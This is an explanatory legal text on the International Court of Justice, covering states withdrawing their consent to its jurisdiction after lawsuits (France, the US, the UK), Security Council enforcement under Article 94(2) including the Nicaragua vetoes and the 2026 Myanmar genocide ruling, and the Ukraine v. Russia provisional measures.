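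The State Department said the United States would still take part in cases that both sides agreed to bring and in cases under treaties that named the Court. Its notice, the U.S. Department of State's *Department of State Letter and Statement* (1985), was published with a statement about taking a dispute with Italy to the Court over a Sicilian subsidiary of the American company Raytheon. The United States filed that case in 1987 and lost it before a chamber in 1989. In 1988 it also proposed a narrower kind of consent, in which Washington and Moscow would agree in advance to accept the Court's rulings on a list of specific disputes, as the Los Angeles Times' *After Rebuffing World Court, U.S. Calls on Moscow to Accept Rulings* reported.

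### France and the Nuclear Tests cases

France left the optional clause in 1974, eleven years before the United States did. On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand had sued it over atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, which spread radioactive fallout. France's declaration under the clause excluded disputes about national defence, so France told the Court that it plainly had no jurisdiction and took no part in the case. The claimants also relied on the General Act of 1928, a treaty on peaceful settlement that had no such exclusion. On 22 June 1973 the judges ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the claimants' territory while the case continued. France tested again that summer and the next.

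In January 1974 France ended its optional-clause declaration and gave notice that it was leaving the General Act, but neither step removed the pending cases. They ended because French leaders had publicly announced that the 1974 series of atmospheric tests would be the last. On 20 December 1974 the Court held by nine votes to six that these statements legally bound France and that, since the claimants had obtained what they wanted, there was nothing left to decide. It never ruled on whether the tests were lawful or made a final ruling on its own jurisdiction.

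The Court also said in its judgment that the claimants could return if France broke its undertaking, and that France's withdrawal from the General Act would not by itself prevent this. New Zealand tried in August 1995, when France was about to resume testing underground. France's withdrawals had removed the bases for New Zealand's 1973 suit, so New Zealand had to present its request as a continuation of that case. The Court dismissed the request a month later by twelve votes to three, because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere.

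### Avena and the two optional protocols

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police who arrest a foreigner to tell the prisoner without delay about the right to contact a consulate. An optional protocol lets its parties take disputes about the convention to the ICJ. Mexico used the protocol in January 2003 to bring a case, known as *Avena*, on behalf of its citizens on death row in the United States. On 31 March 2004 the judges found that American authorities had failed to tell 51 Mexicans about this right as the convention required. They required the United States to review the convictions and sentences and consider whether the breach had harmed the defence.

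President George W. Bush tried to comply with the judgment by instructing state courts on 28 February 2005 to give effect to it. To prevent another ruling, his Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, notified the UN on 7 March that the United States was withdrawing from the protocol.

His attempt to comply failed in the US Supreme Court. In *Medellín v. Texas*, decided on 25 March 2008, the court accepted that *Avena* bound the United States under international law. But it held, by six votes to three, that American courts could not enforce the judgment without legislation from Congress, and that the president could not on his own authority order state courts to apply it. José Medellín, one of the prisoners in the Mexican case, had been sentenced to death in Texas for his part in the murder of two teenage girls.

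In June 2008, three years after the American withdrawal, Mexico asked the Court to interpret its earlier judgment. The Court held that Article 60 of the Statute allows such a request even if the original basis of jurisdiction no longer exists. In July it ordered the United States to ensure that Texas did not execute Medellín or four other Mexicans while it considered the request. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August. In January 2009 the Court rejected Mexico's request for interpretation but found unanimously that the execution had breached its order.

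The United States left a similar protocol on diplomatic relations much faster. On 28 September 2018 Palestine sued the United States for moving its embassy to Jerusalem, arguing that an embassy must stand on the territory of the state that receives it. Five days later John Bolton, the national security adviser, announced that the United States was withdrawing from the protocol. The same day, the United States decided to end the 1955 Treaty of Amity with Iran. The UN received the notice of withdrawal from the protocol on 12 October. Palestine's case remained on the Court's list, and in 2021 Palestine asked to postpone the hearings.

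Neither protocol contains a withdrawal clause, and no later claimant has tested whether the United States could leave immediately. The United States remains a party to both Vienna conventions, so it still owes other states the same duties towards prisoners and diplomats. But it can no longer sue under the protocols itself, as it did successfully against Iran after the seizure of its Tehran embassy in 1979.

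### The United Kingdom after winning

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, applied to sue all nine nuclear-armed states on 24 April 2014. It argued that they had failed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had optional-clause declarations, so only those three cases went ahead. Britain appeared and objected that no dispute had existed between the two countries before the application.

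On 5 October 2016 the judges split eight to eight on this objection, and the Court's French president, Ronny Abraham, broke the tie with his casting vote. The majority held that a dispute exists only if the defendant knew, or could not have failed to know, that the claimant positively opposed its views. It found that general criticism of nuclear states at conferences had not given Britain that notice. The judges from all five great powers voted for this result, and the eight who voted against it included James Crawford, an Australian.

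The Marshall Islands could easily have repaired the defect by sending Britain a clear written complaint, waiting for a reply and suing again. On 22 February 2017 the British government closed that route by adding the nuclear weapons exception to its declaration. It also required any claimant to give six months' written notice of its dispute and its intention to sue. Because Britain can change its declaration with immediate effect, it could use the notice period to exclude the subject of the complaint and leave the claimant without a case. An exception dating from 1957 already required claimants to have accepted compulsory jurisdiction for at least twelve months.

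### When states leave, and what remains

Every one of these exits followed a lawsuit, but at very different stages.

| Consent ended or narrowed | Preceding case | Stage when the state acted |
|---|---|---|
| France, optional clause and General Act, January 1974 | Nuclear Tests | Six months after an interim order |
| United States, optional clause, October 1985 | Nicaragua | Ten months after losing on jurisdiction |
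| United States, consular protocol, March 2005 | Avena | Eleven months after losing on the merits |
| United States, diplomatic protocol, October 2018 | Palestine | Days after the application |
| United Kingdom, optional clause, February 2017 | Marshall Islands | Four months after winning |

The table leaves out cases after which no state withdrew, so it does not show that a lawsuit usually leads a great power to withdraw consent. The United States stayed in the consular protocol after Paraguay sued it in 1998 and after it lost to Germany in 2001, and withdrew only after a third case.

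Most of the withdrawals were narrow. During the cases brought against them in 1973 and 1984, France and the United States each ended two sources of the Court's jurisdiction, both of which the applicants had relied on. In 2018 Bolton promised a review of every agreement that might still expose the United States to binding rulings by the Court, but the United States did not leave every treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction.

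Most of the latest withdrawals have been from the International Criminal Court (ICC). Hungary gave notice in June 2025, two months after hosting Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, despite the court's warrant for his arrest. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their departure that September. None of the four is a great power, and the ICC's treaty requires a year's notice.

Israel's experience shows that withdrawing one form of consent to the Court's jurisdiction can leave others in place. Israel ended its declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in November 1985, six weeks after the United States gave notice that it would end its own, but South Africa could still sue it in December 2023 under the Genocide Convention. Shalev (2024), in a paper for the Kohelet Policy Forum, an Israeli think tank, complained that the Court was using that convention to extend its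 jurisdiction to every kind of political conflict, and urged Israel to reconsider its relationship with the Court. Israel accepted the convention's clause on the Court without a reservation, so it would have to leave the convention to withdraw that consent too.

A claimant that expects a great power to withdraw its consent has good reason to file quickly, but it may have to wait. Many treaty clauses require negotiations first, and the Marshall Islands lost because it had not made its complaint clear enough before suing. A formal complaint also gives the defendant warning and a chance to withdraw before the case is filed. If the treaty requires long notice of withdrawal, the claimant may still have time to negotiate and file. It has no such protection if the court's jurisdiction rests on an optional-clause declaration that the defendant can change overnight.

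## Enforcing a judgment through the Security Council

When a state ignores a judgment of the International Court of Justice, its opponent can turn to the UN Security Council under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter. The Council may, "if it deems necessary", recommend or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment. Nicaragua took its judgment to the Council in 1986, and the United States vetoed the resolutions that followed. In November 2026 Myanmar dismissed a genocide ruling against it as unfair, and France cited Article 94 in response. Myanmar has no veto, but China or Russia could veto a resolution to enforce the ruling.

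### What Article 94(2) allows

The article allows only "the other party", meaning the opponent of the state that has failed to comply, to take the matter to the Council. Allies, neighbours and injured companies cannot use the article, but they may still get the subject discussed, because any UN member can bring a dangerous dispute to the Council's attention and the Council's president must call a meeting if any of its fifteen members asks for one.

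The League of Nations had a firmer rule on paper. Article 13 of its Covenant provided that if a state failed to carry out a decision, the League's Council "shall propose" steps to give effect to it. The Charter's drafters wrote "may" and added "if it deems necessary", so the Security Council can decline to act without giving a reason.

If the Council does act, it can make a recommendation, which is not binding, or a decision, which binds every UN member under Article 25 of the Charter. It could therefore order members to freeze a defaulting state's assets until that state paid. Lawyers disagree about whether the Council would first have to find a threat to international peace, as it must before imposing sanctions under Chapter VII. Article 94(2) contains no such condition, which favours treating it as a separate power, though military force would be hard to justify over an unpaid debt alone.

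Article 94 also leaves doubt about whether the Council can enforce the Court's interim orders. Article 94(1) requires compliance with any "decision", but Article 94(2) refers only to a "judgment". The question arose in 1951, when Iran ignored an interim order in a case over the nationalisation of a British oil company. Britain asked the Council to act, and Iran replied that the Council had no power to. In October the Council postponed the debate until the Court had ruled on its own jurisdiction, and in 1952 the Court found that it had none.

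The gap matters less in practice because the Council can respond to an interim order under its general powers over peace and security. The Council cited such an order in December 1979, when it called on Iran to free the American hostages in Tehran, and another in April 1993, during the war in Bosnia.

### Why a permanent member can vote in its own case

A Council resolution on a non-procedural matter needs nine votes in favor and no vote against from a permanent member. Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under a similar provision on regional settlement. Enforcement of judgments falls under Article 94, which is in Chapter XIV, so on the plain text a permanent member that has lost at the International Court of Justice may veto a resolution to enforce the judgment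 against it.

There is a respectable argument that the losing state must abstain when a resolution merely calls on it to comply. Such a resolution looks much like a recommendation for settling a dispute, and parties to a dispute must abstain from votes under Chapter VI. The argument is weaker for binding measures, and Council practice gives it little support. Members have seldom abstained on this ground since 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its own complaint about Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires.

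### The vetoes of 1986

Nicaragua asked the Council to meet in July 1986, a month after it won its case. Its president, Daniel Ortega, spoke in New York. Congo, Ghana, Madagascar, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates sponsored a draft resolution, S/18250, calling for full compliance with the judgment. The United States vetoed it on 31 July.

In October, as Congress completed its approval of $100 million for the contras, Nicaragua returned to the Security Council and this time expressly invoked Article 94. The United States also vetoed this draft, S/18428, which called for "full and immediate compliance". Six days later the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted a resolution with the same demand.

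| 1986 vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, 31 July | 11 | 1 (United States) | 3 (France, Thailand, United Kingdom) |
| Security Council, 28 October | 11 | 1 (United States) | 3 (France, Thailand, United Kingdom) |
| General Assembly, 3 November | 94 | 3 (El Salvador, Israel, United States) | 47 |

Both Council drafts received two more votes than they needed, with the American allies Australia and Denmark voting in favor. Neither draft would have imposed sanctions or set a deadline, but the United States vetoed even a request that it comply, and its representatives continued to deny that the Court had jurisdiction. The Chapter VI argument is stronger for the July draft, because Nicaragua had not yet invoked Article 94 and the text only called for compliance. However, the Council treated the American vote as a valid veto both times.

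The Assembly repeated its call each year until 1989. Its resolutions on such matters do not bind states, and American money continued to reach the contras.

### How the compensation claim ended

In March 1988 Nicaragua filed a claim for billions of dollars in reparation, and the United States filed nothing in reply.

Violeta Chamorro defeated Ortega in the February 1990 presidential election. Before she took office that April, the outgoing Sandinista majority in the legislature passed a law obliging the government to pursue the claim. But her government depended on American aid, and American officials pressed it to drop the case. The new legislature repealed the law in June 1991. On 12 September Nicaragua told the Court it was giving up all further rights of action in the case, and the Court removed the case from its list two weeks later. The United States forgave about $260 million of Nicaraguan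 debt that year.

Nicaragua may have obtained something for its judgment in this way, but no one can tell how much came from the claim and how much from Washington's wish to help a government it preferred. The United States never paid reparation as such, and the judges never decided how much it owed.

### A power the Council has not used

The Council has never acted under Article 94(2), as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted after the Myanmar ruling, and states have rarely asked it to. Honduras did so in January 2002, complaining that El Salvador was not carrying out a 1992 judgment on their border.

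The Council has been more useful where the losing state was willing to comply. After the Court awarded the Aouzou Strip to Chad in February 1994, Libya agreed to leave. At both governments' request, the Council sent a small observer mission to confirm the withdrawal, without using Article 94(2).

### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In November 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the army's campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The campaign drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. The Gambia had suffered no harm and based its case on the interest that all parties to the convention share in seeing it observed. On 19 November 2026 the Court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before found a state responsible for committing that crime.

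The judges kept the strict test from earlier cases, under which an intent to destroy the group must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. The six dissenters thought the majority had not ruled out other explanations, according to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). The Court also found that Myanmar had breached the interim order of January 2020. It required Myanmar to end continuing breaches, allow the Rohingya to return safely, and pay compensation where it could not restore what they had lost. Myanmar must report on restitution or compensation within two years.

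Myanmar's president, Min Aung Hlaing, commanded the armed forces during the campaign. On 20 November his spokeswoman called the judgment unfair, and on 25 November he told his cabinet that Myanmar would not comply with requirements it considered "inappropriate", as reported in Anews' *Myanmar says it will not comply with ‘inappropriate’ parts of Rohingya genocide* (2026). He did not identify those requirements. Unlike the United States, which walked out in 1985, Myanmar argued its case for seven years, took part to the end, and then refused to accept part of the result.

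Britain called for a Council session on the day of the judgment. France announced on 21 November that it would also seek a meeting and noted that the Charter lets the Council enforce the Court's rulings, as The Times of Israel's *France calls for UN Security Council action after Myanmar rejects ICJ genocide* (2026) reported. Neither government proposed a specific measure in its statement. As Council members, both can have a meeting called, but the right under Article 94(2) to ask the Council to enforce the judgment belongs to The Gambia.

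The Council scheduled closed consultations for 25 November and a private meeting for 7 December, both at Britain's request, according to *Rights groups urge sanctions after top UN court finds Myanmar committed genocide*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. Closed consultations leave no official record, and the Council publishes only a short communiqué after a private meeting. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told the Associated Press that immediate action was unlikely and that China and Russia would probably block any attempt at enforcement.

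China's foreign ministry complained of "jurisdiction overreach and expanded interpretation". The Straits Times' *Myanmar says UN court ruling finding it responsible for Rohingya genocide ‘unfair’* adds that the Chinese judge, Xue Hanqin, voted for Myanmar on all but one count. She had already dissented alone in 2022, when the Court held that The Gambia could sue without having suffered an injury.

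The United States responded cautiously. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had concluded in 2022 that Myanmar's army committed genocide, but the State Department said it was studying the decision and stressed the proper interpretation of the convention and the need to prevent "politicisation" of the Court. The ruling could affect South Africa's genocide case against Israel, an American ally. Human Rights Watch reported that before the ruling, US officials had pressed the Court and its judges about the legal threshold for genocide.

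On the day of the judgment, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and signed a declaration on peace. In it they emphasised state consent and warned that the International Criminal Court "and other similar bodies" must not abuse their jurisdiction, according to JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit*. The declaration did not name the ICJ or Myanmar, so it is weak evidence of how the three countries will vote on this judgment. Forti's prediction is so far the only basis for assessing Russia's position on enforcement.

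### Whether the veto also protects allies

A permanent member can veto a resolution against any state. Even under the broadest reading of Article 27(3), China could vote on a resolution against Myanmar, because China is not a party to the case. In that respect, a veto cast to protect an ally has a stronger legal basis than the veto the United States cast to protect itself in 1986.

Six years earlier, the United States had been the country seeking enforcement. Iran had defied the Court's interim order to release the American hostages, and in January 1980 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution that would have imposed economic sanctions on Iran. In February 2024 the United States vetoed a draft demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, weeks after the Court had issued interim orders against Israel. The Gaza case is only a partial parallel because those orders had not required a ceasefire.

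China and Russia vetoed a resolution on Myanmar in January 2007, before the case began. China has also protected Myanmar without using its veto. In February 2020 the Council discussed the Court's interim order but could not agree on a statement because China and Vietnam objected, according to diplomats quoted in ABC News' *UN takes no action on order against Myanmar on Rohingyas*. All fifteen members must agree to a Council statement, so Vietnam could have blocked this one alone.

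This protection depends on what the great power wants at the time. In December 2022 China and Russia abstained on a resolution that demanded an end to violence in Myanmar but contained no sanctions, and it passed with twelve votes. University of Manchester's *Myanmar genocide ruling presents China with a dilemma* points out that China is a close partner of Myanmar and has large economic interests in Rakhine, the state where the killings took place. Those interests give China a reason to oppose sanctions, but also a reason to want the region stable. China could also argue that Myanmar has not yet failed to provide reparation because it has two years to report on it, although the duty to stop continuing breaches has no such grace period.

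Different great powers may also block different measures. Amnesty International wants the Council to refer Myanmar to the International Criminal Court, but the Associated Press considered an American veto almost certain because the United States has sanctioned the court.

### Pressure outside the Council

The General Assembly can demand compliance when the Council does not, as it did for Nicaragua. Forti thought The Gambia might eventually seek such a resolution. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, has promised an informal dialogue on the ruling. He is also the foreign minister of Bangladesh, which shelters about 1.2 million Rohingya. Since 2022 the Assembly has also been required to meet within ten working days of any veto. A great power that vetoes enforcement must therefore expect a public debate, though not a binding result.

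National courts have done little to enforce the ICJ's judgments. Americans living in Nicaragua sued their government in Washington to stop it from funding the contras, arguing that the funding violated the 1986 judgment. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1988, holding that private people could not enforce Article 94 and that Congress could override a treaty by passing a later law. The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Medellín* twenty years later. A winning state could try to seize the loser's property abroad, but immunity rules generally protect embassies, warships and central bank reserves. A government awarded compensation for a destroyed data centre would have to find commercial assets and a national court willing to treat the judgment as an enforceable debt.

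Governments can hold assets more easily than courts can seize them. In 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for damage to its warships in the Corfu Channel, and Albania refused. Britain, France and the United States controlled gold that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943 and that Albania claimed. In 1951 they agreed that any Albanian share would go to Britain towards the judgment. The gold was still in London in 1992, when Albania agreed to pay $2 million to settle the dispute.

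The United States used a freeze on a much larger scale against Iran. It blocked Iranian government assets ten days after the seizure of its embassy in Tehran in November 1979, before the Court had made any order. Iran released the hostages in January 1981 under an agreement that unfroze nearly $8 billion. Most of that money repaid bank loans or went into escrow, and Iran received only about $2.9 billion. The freeze probably did more to free the hostages than the judgment the United States had won from the Court. But in both cases the creditor was a great power that already had the debtor's assets within reach. A small state that froze American or Chinese reserves would have to expect retaliation.

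Other states can also act against a government that ignores a ruling. After the Myanmar judgment, Britain expelled the country's defence attaché, announced asset freezes and travel bans on five senior officers, and began preparing a ban on supplying aviation fuel, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo (2026). A government needs no judgment to expel a diplomat or refuse a visa, but freezing a state's own reserves usually has to be justified as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act taken in response to an earlier breach. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of international law, left open whether states that have suffered no injury may take countermeasures. A judgment makes it much harder for the target to deny the breach, but it does not settle whether uninjured states may respond in this way.

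Support for the ruling has been uneven even among states that took part in the case. On 23 November, Britain, The Gambia and twelve other countries declared in FCDO's *Joint Statement on the International Court of Justice decision on Myanmar* (2026) that the judgment binds Myanmar. Of the eleven states that had intervened in the case, only Belgium, Britain and Canada signed, as YAC News' *Canada joins 13 countries backing Rohingya genocide ruling* (2026) reported. France did not sign, although it was seeking a Council meeting. Vietnam was preparing to host Min Aung Hlaing at two regional summits the following weekend.

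## Ukraine v. Russia: a court order during a war

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 26 February, Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice and asked for provisional measures, the Court's binding interim orders. On 16 March the judges ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia kept fighting, and almost two years later the Court held that it had no jurisdiction over the claim behind the order.

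### What a state must prove to obtain an interim order

A request for provisional measures must pass four tests:

1. The treaty or declaration that the claimant relies on must appear, at first sight, to give the Court jurisdiction. Lawyers call this prima facie jurisdiction.
2. The rights that the claimant wants to protect must be plausible. The claimant need not prove that it has them.
3. There must be a link between those rights and the measures requested.
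4. The matter must be urgent, meaning that there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights before the final judgment.

Since 2009 the Court has required that the rights a state claims be plausible, and a request can fail on that test alone. In September 2025 Equatorial Guinea asked the Court to stop France from selling a confiscated mansion on avenue Foch in Paris. The Centre for International Law reports that the judges refused by thirteen votes to two. The UN anti-corruption treaty required France only to "give priority consideration" to returning such property, so Equatorial Guinea had no plausible right to the building, and the judges did not consider the other tests.

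A claimant has to show less to meet these tests than to win a final judgment, because the judges may have only days to decide and cannot yet make final findings of fact. The Court may therefore issue an order and later find that it never had jurisdiction. The urgency test also concerns future harm, so a state whose data centre had already been destroyed would have to show that further harm could follow.

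### LaGrand and the binding force of interim orders

An Arizona court had sentenced the brothers Karl and Walter LaGrand, both German citizens, to death for a killing during an attempted bank robbery in 1982. The authorities had not told them they could contact the German consulate. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany sued the United States on 2 March, the day before Walter's execution date. The next day, without a hearing, the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution. The US Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that such orders were not binding, and Arizona executed Walter that evening.

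In June 2001 the judges settled the question against the United States. The English text of Article 41 of the Statute reads like advice, but the French text, *doivent être prises*, is closer to "must be taken". Both texts are authentic, so the judges looked to the Statute's purpose. The Court exists to settle disputes by binding decisions, and it could not do so if a party were free to destroy the disputed rights while the case was pending. The judges held, by thirteen votes to two, that the United States had breached the order.

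So it was already clear when the judges ruled on Ukraine's request in 2022 that their order would be binding. They restated the *LaGrand* rule in the order.

### A false accusation as a basis for jurisdiction

Russia has never accepted the optional clause, so Ukraine needed a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction. Article IX of the Genocide Convention sends disputes about its "interpretation, application or fulfilment" to the ICJ. The Soviet Union joined the convention in 1954 with a reservation to that article, which it withdrew in March 1989. Ukraine, a Soviet republic that had joined separately, withdrew its own reservation a few weeks later.

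Ukraine complained that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide and had used the accusation as a pretext for war. This was an unusual claim, because a claimant under the Genocide Convention normally accuses the defendant of genocide. Since 2014 Russia's Investigative Committee had been opening criminal cases, citing the convention, against senior Ukrainian officials over an alleged genocide of Russian speakers in the Luhansk and Donetsk regions. In his speech announcing the invasion, President Vladimir Putin said its purpose was to protect people from "abuse and genocide by the Kiev regime". Ukraine asked the Court to declare that no genocide had taken place in the two regions and that Russia could not lawfully act against Ukraine on the basis of a false claim. It also asked for reparation.

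The argument's obvious weakness was that Putin had cited self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter as his legal basis and had not mentioned the convention in his speech. Ukraine therefore had to present the war as a dispute about genocide.

Ukraine also filed only hours after its foreign ministry issued a statement rejecting Russia's accusation and use of force. Russia later argued that it could not have known of the statement in time, so no dispute existed when Ukraine filed. The judges rejected this objection by fifteen votes to one in 2024, citing years of Russian accusations and Ukrainian denials. The Marshall Islands had failed in 2016 to show that a dispute existed when it filed.

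### The order of 16 March 2022

On 1 March Joan Donoghue, the American judge who was then the Court's president, wrote to Russia that it needed to act in a way that would let any order still have an effect. Russia's ambassador replied on 5 March that his government would not attend the hearing. On 7 March, shortly after the hearing closed, he sent a document on jurisdiction in which Russia argued that the convention does not regulate the use of force and asked the Court to remove the case from its list.

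The judges regretted Russia's absence but considered its document, as the court had done with American material in the Nicaragua case. This let Russia present its main argument without answering questions about it.

In *Allegations of Genocide* (2022), the International Court of Justice found that the acts Ukraine complained of appeared capable of falling within the Genocide Convention. Russia's claim of self-defence did not rule this out, because the same conduct can raise disputes under more than one treaty. The judges reasoned that a state must carry out its duty to prevent genocide in good faith and within the limits of international law. They had no evidence to support Russia's allegation of genocide, and they doubted that the convention allows one state to use force in another to stop an alleged genocide. They therefore concluded that Ukraine had a plausible right not to be subjected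 to military operations for that purpose.

The link was easy to show, since suspending the operations would directly protect that right. The urgency was also clear. The judges cited civilian deaths, people without water, electricity or medicine, and a General Assembly resolution of 2 March that described attacks on schools and hospitals.

The judges ordered Russia to suspend the military operations it had begun on 24 February and to ensure that armed units it directed or supported did nothing to further them. The order went beyond Ukraine's request, which covered only operations whose stated purpose was to prevent or punish genocide. These two measures each passed by thirteen votes to two. The judges also unanimously ordered both states not to aggravate the dispute. They declined to require Russia to report on its compliance.

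Kirill Gevorgian of Russia and Xue Hanqin of China voted against the first two measures. Gevorgian thought the dispute was really about the use of force and lay outside the convention. Xue supported an end to the fighting but did not think the measures protected any right that Ukraine could plausibly claim under the convention. Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco voted for the order because of the suffering in Ukraine, but wrote that he was not convinced the convention allowed a state to bring a case over accusations made against it.

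Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said on 17 March that Russia could not take the ruling into account. He argued that both sides had to agree before it could take effect, but the court needs the parties' consent only for jurisdiction. Ukraine had no remedy in the Security Council, because Russia could veto a resolution even if Article 94(2) of the UN Charter covered interim orders.

### The invasion as a breach of an older order

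Ukraine had another case pending, brought in January 2017 under the conventions against terrorist financing and racial discrimination. It concerned Russian support for armed groups in eastern Ukraine and Russia's treatment of Crimean Tatars and ethnic Ukrainians in occupied Crimea. On 19 April 2017 the Court ordered Russia not to maintain limits on the Tatars' representative institutions, including their council, the Mejlis, and to make education in Ukrainian available. It also ordered both states not to aggravate the dispute.

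In its final judgment on 31 January 2024, the Court rejected most of Ukraine's claims. It found that Russia had failed to investigate alleged financing of terrorism and had breached the racial discrimination convention in the way it ran schooling in Ukrainian. It did not find that the ban on the Mejlis was racial discrimination, but it held by eleven votes to four that Russia had breached the 2017 order by keeping the ban in place.

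A state can therefore breach an interim order through conduct that the underlying treaty turns out not to forbid, because the order is separately binding until the case ends.

The judges also held, by ten votes to five, that Russia had broken the order not to aggravate the dispute when it recognised the self-declared republics in Donetsk and Luhansk and launched its "special military operation". They considered a declaration of these breaches sufficient and awarded Ukraine no compensation.

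### The judgment of 2 February 2024

Two days later the judges ruled on Russia's preliminary objections in the genocide case. Russia had raised six objections in October 2022 and sent a full legal team to argue them in September 2023. The Court admitted 32 of the 33 states that had asked to intervene (International Court of Justice, 2024), rejecting the United States because of its reservation to Article IX.

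The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Allegations of Genocide* (2024) divided the case into two parts. In the first, Ukraine asked the court to find that there was no credible evidence that it was responsible for genocide in Donetsk and Luhansk. In the second, it claimed that Russia had breached the convention by using force and recognising the two republics on the basis of a false accusation.

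For the claim about force, the judges asked whether Russia's conduct, if Ukraine proved all of it, could breach Articles I and IV of the convention, which require states to prevent genocide and punish those who commit it. Ukraine argued that Russia had invoked the convention in bad faith and had gone beyond what international law permits, not that Russia had failed to prevent or punish genocide.

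The majority rejected both arguments, and the claim failed by twelve votes to four. Good faith governs how a state performs its obligations but does not create new ones. A state that abuses a treaty to justify an attack will lose any defence based on that treaty, but the abuse does not by itself breach it. A state must stay within the law when it acts to prevent genocide, but the limits on force come from the UN Charter and customary law. If Russia had crossed those limits, it had broken those rules and not the Genocide Convention.

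Donoghue, Julia Sebutinde, Patrick Robinson and Hilary Charlesworth dissented on this point. Most of the intervening states had also supported Ukraine's reading, under which a state that invokes the duty to prevent genocide as a pretext for an invasion has failed to perform that duty in good faith. This argument has some force, since it would be odd if a state could misuse the convention so badly without breaching it. But accepting it would have let the judges rule on the lawfulness of a war whenever the attacker used the word genocide, although the parties had consented to a ruling on a narrower question.

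Nine of the thirteen judges who had voted in 2022 to order Russia to suspend its invasion held in 2024 that the Court had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim about Russia's use of force. They included Yves Daudet, whom Ukraine had chosen to sit in the case. Their votes are legally consistent, because the 2022 order required only that the Court appear to have jurisdiction. But the 2024 decision depended on the meaning of two short treaty articles, not on new evidence, and Russia had raised the same objection before the 2022 order.

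### What became of the 2022 order

In 2024 the Court upheld Russia's objection but let part of Ukraine's case proceed, and it left open whether the order remained in force. When the Court found that it lacked jurisdiction in Britain's oil case against Iran in 1952, and in Georgia's case against Russia in 2011, it declared that its interim measures had lapsed.

Russia's duty to suspend the invasion probably ended on 2 February 2024. That duty protected the right Ukraine claimed under the convention not to be attacked on a pretext of genocide, and that right was no longer part of the case. The duty not to aggravate the dispute may continue, because a dispute is still pending. In April 2026, Quell described Russia's attacks as violating an ICJ order, which is doubtful if she meant the order to suspend the invasion.

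This does not excuse Russia's conduct during the 23 months when the order plainly bound it. In its Memorial, Ukraine had asked the Court to find that Russia had breached the order and, separately, to award reparation. The Court treated all of Ukraine's reparation claims as part of the case it dismissed, but did not specifically address the requested finding. In *LaGrand*, it had held that jurisdiction over a case includes jurisdiction to decide whether a party obeyed an interim order. No ruling has settled whether that holding applies here. Ukraine can argue that it does because the Court kept part of the case, while Russia can reply that the measures it broke protected a claim over which the Court never had jurisdiction.

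### Russia's counter-claims

The surviving claim concerned only whether there was credible evidence that Ukraine, the claimant, had itself committed genocide. Russia's conduct was no longer at issue, and Ukraine could win only a declaration. Gevorgian agreed with dismissing the claim about force and wanted the surviving claim dismissed too. In his *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Gevorgian*, he argued that a state should not be able to ask the Court to certify its own good behaviour.

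Russia then pressed its accusation through counter-claims in its Counter-Memorial, the main written defence, which it filed on 18 November 2024, according to the International Court of Justice's *Counter-claims made by the Russian Federation* (2025). Russia alleged that Ukraine had committed, attempted or been complicit in genocide in the Donbas (Donetsk and Luhansk), and had failed to prevent or punish it. Ukraine objected to the admission of the counter-claims.

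A counter-claim must fall within the Court's jurisdiction and be directly connected, in fact and in law, to the original claim. On 5 December 2025 the judges admitted Russia's counter-claims by eleven votes to four. Both sides' claims concerned the same region, overlapping periods and the same treaty, and the judges thought it more efficient and consistent to hear them together. Russia had also used its right to appoint a judge for the case, naming Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (EJIL: Talk!, *The Allegations of Genocide Case and Russia’s Judge Ad Hoc*).

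The judges decided only to hear the counter-claims. TASS, the Russian state news agency, presented the decision as recognition that Moscow's arguments were valid, while the Kyiv newspaper ZN.UA denied in *Russia’s Counterclaim at the International Court of Justice* that it was a victory for Moscow. Russia must now prove an accusation for which the judges had seen no evidence in 2022, under the same strict test of intent that the Court applied to Myanmar.

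The decision does put Ukraine at a disadvantage, however. Ukraine could be found responsible for genocide, while its own claim can no longer lead to such a finding against Russia. *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v. Russia Genocide Case* (Ruseishvili and Solomakha, 2026) counts eight counter-claims. Both writers work for the International Partnership for Human Rights. A briefing paper by that group and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic warned that Russia was turning the proceedings into a wide-ranging attack on the state it had invaded. That is a fair description of Russia's aim, but Ukraine had asked the court to declare it innocent and could have expected Russia to seek the opposite finding.

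In late 2026 the case is still in written pleadings on the merits. In December 2025 the International Court of Justice authorised one more pleading from each side, according to its press release *Allegations of Genocide* (2025). Ukraine's is due on 7 December 2026 and Russia's on 7 December 2027, so a final judgment before 2028 is unlikely.

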